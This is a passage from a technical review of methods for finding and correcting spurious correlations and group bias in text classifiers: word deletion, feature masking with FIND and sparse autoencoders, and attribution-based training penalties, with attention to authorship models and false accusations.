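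The changes were mostly small. Their standard deviation was about 0.02 with 500 labelled texts and 0.01 with 5,000. Edits also helped under very strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, and in a pilot with only five labelled texts. But these models were poor both before and after editing, and those in the pilot were about as good as guessing. The amount of labelled data affected the final F1 far more than the edits did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that people might use their time better by labelling. This agrees with EluciDebug, where editing helped mainly because the classifier had started with only ten messages.

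The human experiment used film reviews and 500 labelled texts, the settings that favoured edits in the simulations. The participants' models still got slightly worse on average. People probably make less consistent choices than the programs did, and the participants stopped after 56 words.

### Why crowd workers succeeded and practitioners did not

Expertise doesn't explain the difference, since the people who improved their models were the crowd workers. The words they were judging mattered more. "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism, and anyone who sees them highlighted can tell that something is wrong. The film reviews had no comparable flaw. Most of the 56 words were at least plausible signs of a reviewer's opinion, so deleting one risked losing information, and participants couldn't be sure which were safe to delete. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of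 NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of such methods, likewise says that the methods help when the training data lead to a poor model, for instance because of biases or artefacts.

The choice of test data probably matters even more. Test texts from the same collection as the training texts usually share its spurious correlations, so removing those correlations lowers the test score. Cleaning the newsgroup classifier by hand lowered its score by 5.4 points on newsgroup messages but raised it by 11.7 on web pages. Wu and colleagues took their test and training reviews from the same collection, so if a participant had deleted a quirk of that collection, the score would have fallen. Their result is good evidence that deleting words is a poor way to raise ordinary accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether deletion can remove spurious correlations. Testing the 25 edited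 models on reviews from another website would have helped to answer that.

The crowd workers saw a varied selection of messages, while the practitioners looked at one word at a time, which may also help explain why their results differed. SP-LIME's advantage over random selection gives this some support, although the extra deletions make the comparison less clear. But Wu and colleagues expected fixing the worst error to do more harm than the other strategies, and in their simulations it did not. Seeing varied examples may matter mainly for finding an artefact, and it helps less when a dataset has no obvious ones.

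The practitioners also worked without feature attribution. They saw how deleting a word changed the model's score, but not which words had determined its prediction for a particular review. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might have led to better edits, and they don't claim that interactive correction fails in general.

### Deleting a word after one unfair attribution

Neither experiment compared error rates between groups of people, so neither can show that deleting words makes a model fairer. Other researchers have since studied repeated corrections aimed at fairness. The two experiments do suggest which deletions are more likely to be safe.

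Suppose an authorship model names the wrong person, and attribution ranks one word highest. If the word is left over from data collection, like "urlLink" in the blog corpus, deleting it is much like deleting "Posting". It will probably do little harm and may help a lot. A low rate of "the" is more like the words in the film reviews. It is plausible evidence of style and may distinguish many authors correctly, so one bad outcome is a weak reason to discard it. "Visa" is in between, since it isn't style but may still carry real information about who wrote a text. The crowd workers only had to judge whether a word had anything to do with religion, which is easier than telling a personal habit from one that a whole group shares.

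Developers should test any deletion on texts that differ from the training data, such as texts on new topics or from another website. Otherwise a good correction may look like a mistake, as it did on the newsgroup messages. They should also report false matches for each group, but groups are often small, which makes overfitting more likely. With 50 test texts by non-native speakers, one text changes the error rate by 2 percentage points. A developer who keeps each deletion that narrows the gap between groups can end up with a model that is fair on those 50 texts but no fairer on other people's. A second set of texts, unused until the end, would reveal this.

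Even a deletion that works may only change who gets accused, as an invented example shows. A model must always name someone, the true author is never among the candidates, and half of the candidates are non-native speakers. Because of a learner habit, it attributes 70% of texts by non-native speakers to other non-native speakers, and only 30% of texts by native speakers. The developer deletes the habit, and both figures become 50%. These are the numbers of false accusations against non-native speakers per 100 texts:

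| Who wrote the 100 texts | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 non-native, 50 native | 35 + 15 = 50 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| 80 non-native, 20 native | 56 + 6 = 62 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

With an even mix of texts by native and non-native speakers, non-native speakers are falsely accused as often as before, though the texts they are accused of writing come from different people. They benefit only if most of the texts under investigation were written by other non-native speakers, and every accusation they avoid falls on an equally innocent native speaker instead.

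## Switching off learned features to reduce gender bias

A neural network builds its own features during training, and each one responds to many related phrases, so there is no word list from which a developer could delete "visa". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues developed FIND, a method that lets people inspect these features and switch off the bad ones. They tested it on classifiers of biographies, tweets, reviews and newsgroup messages, not on authorship models.

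### Thirty word clouds

The networks were small, with 30 features each. A feature scans the text in windows of two, three or four words and takes its value from the phrase that activates it most. A final layer weighs the 30 values and turns them into a probability for each class.

To find out which phrases a feature responds to, FIND uses an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the feature's value and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

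$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the amount that unit $k$ passes back, $z_{jk}$ is unit $j$'s contribution to unit $k$, and the sum covers all units that feed into $k$. The shares eventually reach the words, but in this kind of network only the words in the winning phrase receive any, so each training text supplies one phrase per feature. A word cloud shows these phrases together, with the strongest in the largest type.

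Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suited. For biographies, the options were "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either". If the majority did not choose the class that the network used the feature for, FIND switched the feature off with a mask:

$$\mathbf{p}=\mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W}\odot\mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}\big)$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ holds the 30 feature values, $\mathbf{W}$ holds the weight of each feature for each class, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds a constant for each class. The mask $\mathbf{Q}$ has the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$ and starts as all ones. The symbol $\odot$ means that matching entries are multiplied, so a column of zeros in $\mathbf{Q}$ removes one feature's effect on every class score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ that add up to 1. FIND then retrains $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ on the original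 training data, keeping the features and mask fixed.

A preliminary test on restaurant reviews suggests that crowd workers can judge features from such word clouds. Switching off the ten features they rated worst raised F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while switching off the ten best lowered it to 0.676. But with LSTM networks, switching off the ten best features hurt performance less than switching off the middle ten, so the word clouds for those networks probably misrepresented the features.

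### Measuring unequal errors

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured gender bias with two quantities, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

$$\mathrm{FPED}=\sum_{t}|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t|\qquad \mathrm{FNED}=\sum_{t}|\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FNR}_t|$$

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates over all texts, and the subscripted versions are the rates for texts that mention group $t$, here men or women. In the biography task, "nurse" is the positive class, so a false positive is a surgeon the model labels as a nurse.

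Suppose that the test has 50 male and 50 female surgeons, and that the model labels 2 of the men and 8 of the women as nurses. The rates are 4% and 16%, and the overall rate is 10%, so

$$\mathrm{FPED}=|0.10-0.04|+|0.10-0.16|=0.12$$

This equals the gap between the two groups, as it always does when every text belongs to exactly one group. In the experiments, a text belonged to a group if it contained a word from that group's list, such as "his" or "wife". A text could therefore belong to both groups or neither, so the measure only approximately equals the gap. Neither measure shows which group is worse off, and both are zero for a model that is wrong about everyone equally often.

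### Surgeons, nurses and abusive tweets

Most of the surgeons in the biographies were men and most of the nurses were women, so a classifier could use gender as a shortcut. The other task was to recognise abusive tweets, using a dataset in which texts about women were disproportionately labelled abusive. The instructions told the crowd workers not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. After they had voted, one annotator went through the clouds again and switched off every feature whose prominent phrases included a gendered word, even if the phrases were also relevant to the task. All figures are averages over three networks:

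| Task | Who chose the features | Features off | FPED | FNED | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | crowd | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Tweets | nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Tweets | crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Tweets | one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

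The biography results are very good. The annotator's rule cut one measure of gender bias by half and the other by three quarters, and the crowd's choices had already caused almost all of the small loss in F1. Some loss was to be expected because gender also predicts occupation in the test biographies. However, the experiment lacked a comparison with networks that had a dozen random features switched off, which would show how much of the improvement came from human judgement.

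On the tweets, the crowd's choices made both bias measures worse. The annotator's rule brought them slightly below their starting values, but it switched off 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by four points. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested the tweet classifiers on Wikipedia comments, where the crowd's choices again increased the bias. The annotator's rule reduced the false-negative measure but left the false-positive measure close to its starting value, and it lowered F1 by about one point.

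### When one feature does two jobs

The crowd workers had to keep or reject each feature as a whole, and most of them reasonably kept features that combined gender with something relevant. One biography feature responded to phrases like "she supervises nursing students", which fit a nurse. In the tweet classifiers, some features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible".

An invented feature shows why neither choice is good. Let $g$ be 1 if a phrase contains "girls" and 0 otherwise, let $a$ be 1 if it contains a harsh word, and let the feature's value be

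$$\max(0,\;2g+2a-1)$$

| Phrase | Value |
|---|---|
| "boys are great" | 0 |
| "girls are great" | 1 |
| "boys are terrible" | 1 |
| "girls are terrible" | 3 |

This feature leads the classifier to rate a compliment to girls as no less abusive than an insult to boys, but switching it off also removes evidence of real abuse.

This explains why the crowd's choices did not remove the bias, but not why the bias grew. Retraining may have increased it. With a dozen other features switched off, the final layer can use only those that remain. If retraining raises the weight of the mixed feature from 0.5 to 0.8, the compliment to girls will score 0.8 higher than the same compliment to boys, up from 0.5. Comparing the weights before and after retraining would test this.

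The tweets were also a harder case because the abusive class included sexist tweets, which often mention women. Gendered words are therefore, to some extent, real evidence of abuse, whereas "she" is evidence that somebody is a nurse only because most nurses are women.

Authorship models probably have many mixed features. A feature that responds to "visa, however," combines a topic with a punctuation habit. Another might combine a preposition typical of learners with a phrase that only one candidate uses.

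### Names in newsgroup messages

FIND did better with the messages about Christianity and atheism, the data on which crowd workers had earlier improved a simpler classifier by deleting words. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had removed the headers and footers this time, but the networks still learned to treat names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider as signs of atheism. Crowd workers voted to switch off an average of 14 of the 30 features. F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, a pattern also seen when workers deleted words.

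There was less to correct in reviews of clothes. The crowd removed six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in parents' positive reviews. Performance on reviews of music, other products and restaurants rose only a little. These tests did not compare groups of people, so they are evidence about spurious correlations but not about fairness.

### Larger networks

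A person can manage to inspect thirty word clouds per network, but BERT has 768 features just before its final layer, and each may respond to several unrelated patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested switching off attention heads instead, as Eshuijs and colleagues later did for actors' names in GPT-2.

Larger models still need correcting. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1, a 2024 language model, named the right occupation for 69% of men's biographies and 76% of women's. The overall gap between men and women was 6 points, but the typical gap within a single occupation (the root mean square) was 28.5 points. The overall gap is smaller because large gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out.

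Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders to get features that people can read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and $f_i$ is how active it is, which is zero for most features on any given word. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the features don't capture.

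Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features in a method called SHIFT, which closely resembles FIND. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then used attribution to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. After reading examples of text that activated each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero.

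They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The correction raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining on the same biased data raised it further to 93.1%. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the correction and 54.0% afterwards, where 50% would mean no relation. The same approach failed with ordinary neurons because hardly any were interpretable.

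This is a stronger test than FIND's, because the training data contained no female professors or male nurses from which the classifier could have learned to separate profession from gender. But Marks and colleagues both built the bias into the data and judged the features, so they knew what to look for. Their claim that the method works when the unwanted signal isn't known in advance still needs a test with people who don't know what the signal is.

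Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the task on larger models. They also introduced CircuitLasso, which selects features with a simple regression and is several times faster. As before, a person had to decide which of them concerned gender. These are the accuracies for whichever of the four groups came out worst:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
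|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

The human workload grows slowly with model size. SHIFT selected 49 features in the smallest model and 71 in the largest, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. But in the Gemma models, switching features off was not enough without retraining.

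*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons this can happen, based on image classifiers. The remaining features may still carry part of the removed signal, or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed features that it does badly without them. In the Gemma models, the measure of gender dependence was already close to 50% before retraining, which suggests that heavy reliance was the cause.

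Concept bottleneck probing lets the classifier use only a text's similarity to a chosen set of concepts. On the largest model, it did as well as the best version of CircuitLasso. When a developer can say in advance what *should* count, listing the permitted concepts may be easier than finding the forbidden ones. This is harder for authorship, because nobody can list every legitimate habit of style.

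*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model in an automated version of SHIFT. Filtering the features with the language model made fairly little difference to the relative scores of different autoencoders (a correlation of 0.81). But this version selected the candidate features using information about the spurious trait that an auditor may not have.

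### Features that are still mixed

Sparse autoencoders reduce the mixing but don't eliminate it. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features in image models stood for "human + male" and "human + female" rather than for gender alone. Removing them also removed information about hair, which the model needed for its task. The remedy was to subtract one from the other:

$$(\text{human}+\text{male})-(\text{human}+\text{female})=\text{male}-\text{female}$$

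and remove only the difference. This works when two features share the part worth keeping. For the "girls" feature in the tweet classifier, a developer would need a matching feature for insults to boys.

In language models, the unwanted signal may be hard to separate from knowledge that the model needs. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that assign a gender to stereotyped subjects such as "the nurse", and switched off the top 50. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%. But for subjects whose gender is part of the word's meaning, such as "the sister", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91% to 80%, a loss that a test of stereotypes alone would have missed.

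*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It used attribution to choose features that link gender to professions. Switching these off helped a model most on sentences where a pronoun contradicts the stereotype, and did not reduce its general competence. The methods and tests differ too much to show which result is more typical. Either way, anyone who switches off features should test whether the model has kept what it was meant to keep, as well as whether the bias has fallen.

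### Auditing detectors of machine-written text

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to authorship. The researchers had a language model write a short description of each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's response to other texts. They masked features whose descriptions scored below a threshold and used the rest in a logistic regression to classify texts as human-written or machine-written.

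The interpretable version could also be more accurate. On one collection of unfamiliar texts, the best masked version had an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 85.6% for a conventional neural detector and 77.7% for a classifier based on Gram2Vec features.

The detectors were almost perfect on academic peer reviews, which made Dugan and colleagues suspicious. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 of its reviews and 11 human ones. Signs of a human author included sentences that start with "I". The double colon may be an accident of the prompt or a real pattern in GPT-4o's writing, and Dugan and colleagues leave that decision to the auditor. The "I" feature may be unfair to reviewers who have learned to avoid the first person in academic writing, because their reviews lack one of the main signs of a human author. Dugan and colleagues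 did not compare error rates between groups of writers.

An auditor also has to trust the descriptions, which can be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the description "responds to Tom" gets a perfect score even though it is wrong. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were near-perfect and the others were too broad to varying degrees. Similarly, a feature described as "missing articles" could respond only to the mistakes of one group of learners.

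*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks 6,144 features of a news classifier by how often the classifier is wrong on texts that activate them, so that an auditor knows where to start. Five PhD students who tried it found the rankings helpful, but some complained that many features had no clear meaning. The tool cannot turn features off or measure fairness. An auditor of an authorship model could rank features by false matches against non-native speakers instead of by all errors, which would put the features most closely associated with those false matches at the top.

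## Penalising reliance on identity words during training

Switching off a feature also discards whatever useful information it carried. A gentler method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an unwanted word gets a high attribution score. The model can still use the word, but only where the improvement in its predictions outweighs the penalty. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers of hate speech and toxic comments, which often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem that penalises neutral and even anti-racist comments.

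### From "I am gay" to a penalty

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small neural network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085. They then trained it with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $I$ is the set of identity words in the comment, $a_i$ is a word's integrated-gradients score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144.

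With the penalty, F1 on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing every identity word with the same placeholder lowered it to 0.607. On template sentences such as "hug ___" and "I hate ___", FPED, one of the two bias measures from the FIND experiments, fell from 2.77 to 0.01. This is a fairly easy test, because the templates contain little besides the identity word and an obviously friendly or hostile word. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the penalised classifier ignores an identity word even when somebody uses it as an insult, and that a person has to write the list of identity words.

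Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a similar penalty to BERT, using 25 group words. Their attribution method masks a word and measures how much the score changes, averaged over many versions of the surrounding words. The penalty therefore discourages a reaction to "black" in any context but leaves the model free to react to particular combinations. They trained on posts from the social network Gab and then ran the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups and presumably contain no hate speech of their own:

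| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the words did, but lowered F1 only about a quarter as much. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, could confirm only part of this. On the Gab data, the weak penalty again reduced false alarms, from 29.5% to 25.4%. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty reduced false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study, but they rose from 8.1% to 9.1% in the repeat. Results varied by two or three percentage points between training runs, so the original reduction on Stormfront may have been due to chance.

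### Swapping one word for another

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They tested separately whether attribution can be used to identify biased predictions, pick the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

The researchers used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and selected comments that mention black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. They trained two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. They also used three decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, and simply asked them whether each comment was toxic. The decoders were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, all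 small by current standards.

An invented comment shows what they measured. Suppose a classifier gives "My Muslim neighbours are at it again" a toxicity probability of 0.62. With "Christian" in place of "Muslim" the probability is 0.40, and with "Jewish" it is 0.50. The other two groups average 0.45, so the *individual unfairness* of the prediction is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17. In general,

$$\mathrm{IU}(x)=\Big|\,f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

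where $g$ is the group that the comment $x$ mentions, $G$ is the set of groups, $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with group $g'$ swapped in, and $f$ is the probability of whichever class the model chose for the original comment.

*Sensitive token reliance* is the attribution score of the identity word in a comment, or the score with the largest absolute value if the comment has several identity words. For example, if masking "Muslim" lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.47, the reliance is 0.15 by the removal method, which Wang and colleagues call occlusion.

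Reliance and unfairness can differ a lot. If a classifier scored the comment 0.62 whichever of the three religions it named, and 0.30 with the word masked, its reliance would be 0.32 and its individual unfairness zero. Naming any religion would raise the score too much, but by the same amount for all three.

*Group disparity* works like FPED, except that it compares each group's error rate or accuracy, $m_g$, with the average across the groups, $\bar m$, instead of the rate over all texts:

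$$\mathrm{Disp}=\sum_{g\in G}\big|m_g-\bar m\big|$$

The disparity equals the gap between groups for race and gender, which have two groups each. It can exceed the largest gap for religion, which has three, so the religion figures aren't comparable with the other two.

A correction can improve individual fairness but worsen group fairness. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the identity words swapped. With BERT on Civil Comments, it reduced average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the disparity in false negatives (toxic comments that the model missed) rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the disparity in false positives rose from 0.5 to 5.9. One likely reason is that comments about different groups differ in more than the group's name, and swapping the name leaves the other differences in place. In *Towards Fairness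 Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on swapped texts made the models treat groups more alike in non-toxic sentences but less alike in toxic ones.

### Finding the biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution identifies biased predictions by calculating the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness. They compared 16 variants of attribution. Gradient methods score each of the numbers that represent a word, and many of the variants differ only in how they combine these scores. The mean keeps the signs of the scores, so 3 and −3 cancel out. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, about 4.2 for the same pair, so it measures how strongly a word affects the prediction but not in which direction.

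These are the correlations for ten of the variants, for race on Civil Comments:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign dropped | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
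| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values, estimated from samples | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2 variants also did well on the other data and models, and in a small test on tweet sentiment. For BERT, reliance accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in unfairness at the best correlation, which is enough to help an auditor decide what to read first. For Qwen3-4B, the best figure is about 10%, so the paper's word "effective" is somewhat too strong.

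A method's faithfulness did not predict how well it found bias. On BERT, for example, the mean version of integrated gradients was much better than the L2 version at finding the words whose removal changed the prediction most, but worse at finding unfair predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover all the words in a text, not just the identity words, and mask words instead of swapping them. Planted-signal tests like those described earlier are therefore not enough to choose a method for a fairness audit.

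Anyone with a list of identity words can swap them and measure the unfairness directly, without attribution. For short comments, swapping would usually be the better audit. Attribution is more useful where a word is easy to mask but has no natural replacement, which is common in authorship.

### People and language models as auditors

Six annotators also tried to spot biased predictions, using 48 comments about race. For each comment they first judged its toxicity themselves, then saw three explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how far the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Wang and colleagues compared these ratings with the measured individual unfairness:

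| Explanation shown | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign dropped | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The explanation people found easiest to interpret was one of the least useful, much as the most comfortable display in the authorship puzzles misled people most. Four of the six annotators said explanations without signs helped them more. However, nobody rated the comments without seeing explanations, so it's unclear how much of the 0.43 people could have achieved from the text alone.

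The researchers also asked language models to act as judges. Qwen3-4B had to say whether each of its own 4,000 predictions about race-related comments had been influenced by stereotypes or biases. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B judged the same predictions. In a second version, the judge listed the five words that had most influenced the decision, and the prediction counted as biased if an identity word was among them. The comparison was a simple rule that flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient L2 scores on identity words. A good judge should flag predictions with high individual unfairness:

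| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Attribution, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers were worse than flagging at random, since the predictions it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but attribution flagged five times as many predictions, and those were more unfair on average than the ones GPT-OSS-120B flagged. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model's account of its own reasons is a poor guide to what it did. Both judges are well behind the best current models, which might do better.

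The half flagged by attribution contains 98% of all the unfairness, which is surprising because the attribution score's correlation with unfairness is only 0.32. When a prediction is highly confident, the model's output is flat, so the gradient is close to zero for *every* word and swapping an identity word changes little. The rule may therefore be partly separating uncertain predictions from confident ones, regardless of the role race played in them. Wang and colleagues got their best results from raw scores and worse results from normalised ones, which fits this explanation. Repeating the test with the scores of ordinary words, such as "the", would show how much of the result is specific to identity words.

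Language models may be better auditors if they don't have to rely on introspection. *When to Invoke* (2026) combines auditing prompts with measurement, comparing the probability of hate for each named group with that for a neutral template.

### Picking the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a model might hope to find the fairest by checking which relies least on identity words. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven versions of each encoder and four of each decoder, most of which included an existing bias correction. They ranked the versions by average reliance on a validation set (texts held back for choosing between models) and compared that ranking with one based on individual unfairness on the test set.

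Some methods did well for one type of bias and badly for another, and none consistently matched simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. For the decoders, this measure ranked all four versions perfectly. It also often took less compute, so there is no good reason to use attribution for this purpose.

This probably happens because corrections change the scale of the attribution scores. A score of 0.2 may be high in one model and ordinary in another, so scores can be useful for ranking predictions within a model without being comparable between models. A buyer would face the same problem when comparing authorship systems by how much weight each gives to topic words.

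Group disparities were even harder to predict. Neither attribution nor the disparities on the validation set predicted the disparities on the test set better than chance. The validation error rates were probably too noisy, since they came from only 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. Someone developing an authorship model with 50 texts by non-native speakers would have the same difficulty.

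### What the penalty improved

For the third use, Wang and colleagues trained the encoders with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

where $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the identity words in a text and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is essentially Liu and Avci's idea with a choice of attribution methods. For most methods they tried five strengths between 0.01 and 100.

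The penalty considerably reduced the disparity in false negatives for race, gender and religion. It also reduced the accuracy disparity for gender, individual unfairness for race, and all the group disparities for religion. Accuracy usually fell only slightly and sometimes rose. The attention-based methods and gradient times input with the L2 norm balanced accuracy and fairness most reliably.

The results were not all good. The paper gives exact figures for integrated gradients, which the researchers tested only on BERT and race. L1, like L2, is a way of combining the scores of a word's numbers, in this case by adding up their absolute values. All figures are in percentage points:

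| Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Disparity in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Disparity in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The disparity in how often the model missed abuse fell sharply, but the disparity in how often it flagged harmless comments rose. (Two values each appear twice, with the same model accuracy each time, which may be a copying error, but the 3.67 is not one of them.) The false-positive disparity was small to begin with, so it had more room to rise than to fall. Still, this measure matters most here because a false positive is the closest equivalent to a false accusation of authorship.

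Earlier work by Dimanov and colleagues had found that such penalties could make models less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose $\alpha$. Dimanov and colleagues chose it by accuracy, whereas they chose it by the harmonic mean of accuracy $A$ and 100 minus the unfairness $U$, both in percent:

$$H=\frac{2A(100-U)}{A+(100-U)}$$

Suppose a weak penalty gives an accuracy of 79.0 and a disparity of 9, and a stronger one gives 78.5 and 3. If we choose by accuracy, we select the weak penalty. If we choose by the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus disparity, we select the stronger one, because its harmonic mean is 86.8 and the weak penalty's is 84.6.

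This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require tuning the same models both ways and comparing them. The finding that group disparities on a validation set don't predict those on a test set also counts somewhat against it, since the researchers used validation disparities to choose the penalty. They also chose a separate model for each measure, so the improvements don't all come from one model that a developer could use.

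Combining the penalty with other corrections reduced individual unfairness further. With balanced training data and an L1 penalty on gradient times input, individual unfairness for race fell to between 0.000 and 0.012 percentage points. A classifier that gives every comment the same score also has an individual unfairness of zero, so values this small need checking against accuracy, which the paper doesn't report for the combined models.

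### Auditing a model after the penalty

A penalty on attribution scores could also lower the scores of identity words while the model still treats groups differently, a kind of accidental fairwashing. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search for biased predictions on BERT models they had trained with a penalty for race.

Occlusion and most L2 variants still worked about as well as before. Attention scores became much less informative, especially in models with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also became less informative in models with a penalty on one of the gradient methods. An auditor should therefore ask which kind of attribution the developer used in training, and avoid that kind. Swapping the identity words is safer still, because it measures the behaviour that the penalty is supposed to change.

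### Clicking on the wrong words

In these experiments the researchers wrote the list of words to penalise. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool that lets users choose the words after seeing the explanations. It highlights the important words in a training text, and the user clicks on a word to mark it "remove" or "add". The user can also mark a word in a list of the most important words across all texts, which applies the mark to every text that contains the word. Each mark sets a target for the word's attribution score, 0 for "remove" and 1 for "add". The tool then retrains the model with a penalty on the distance between the scores and the targets.

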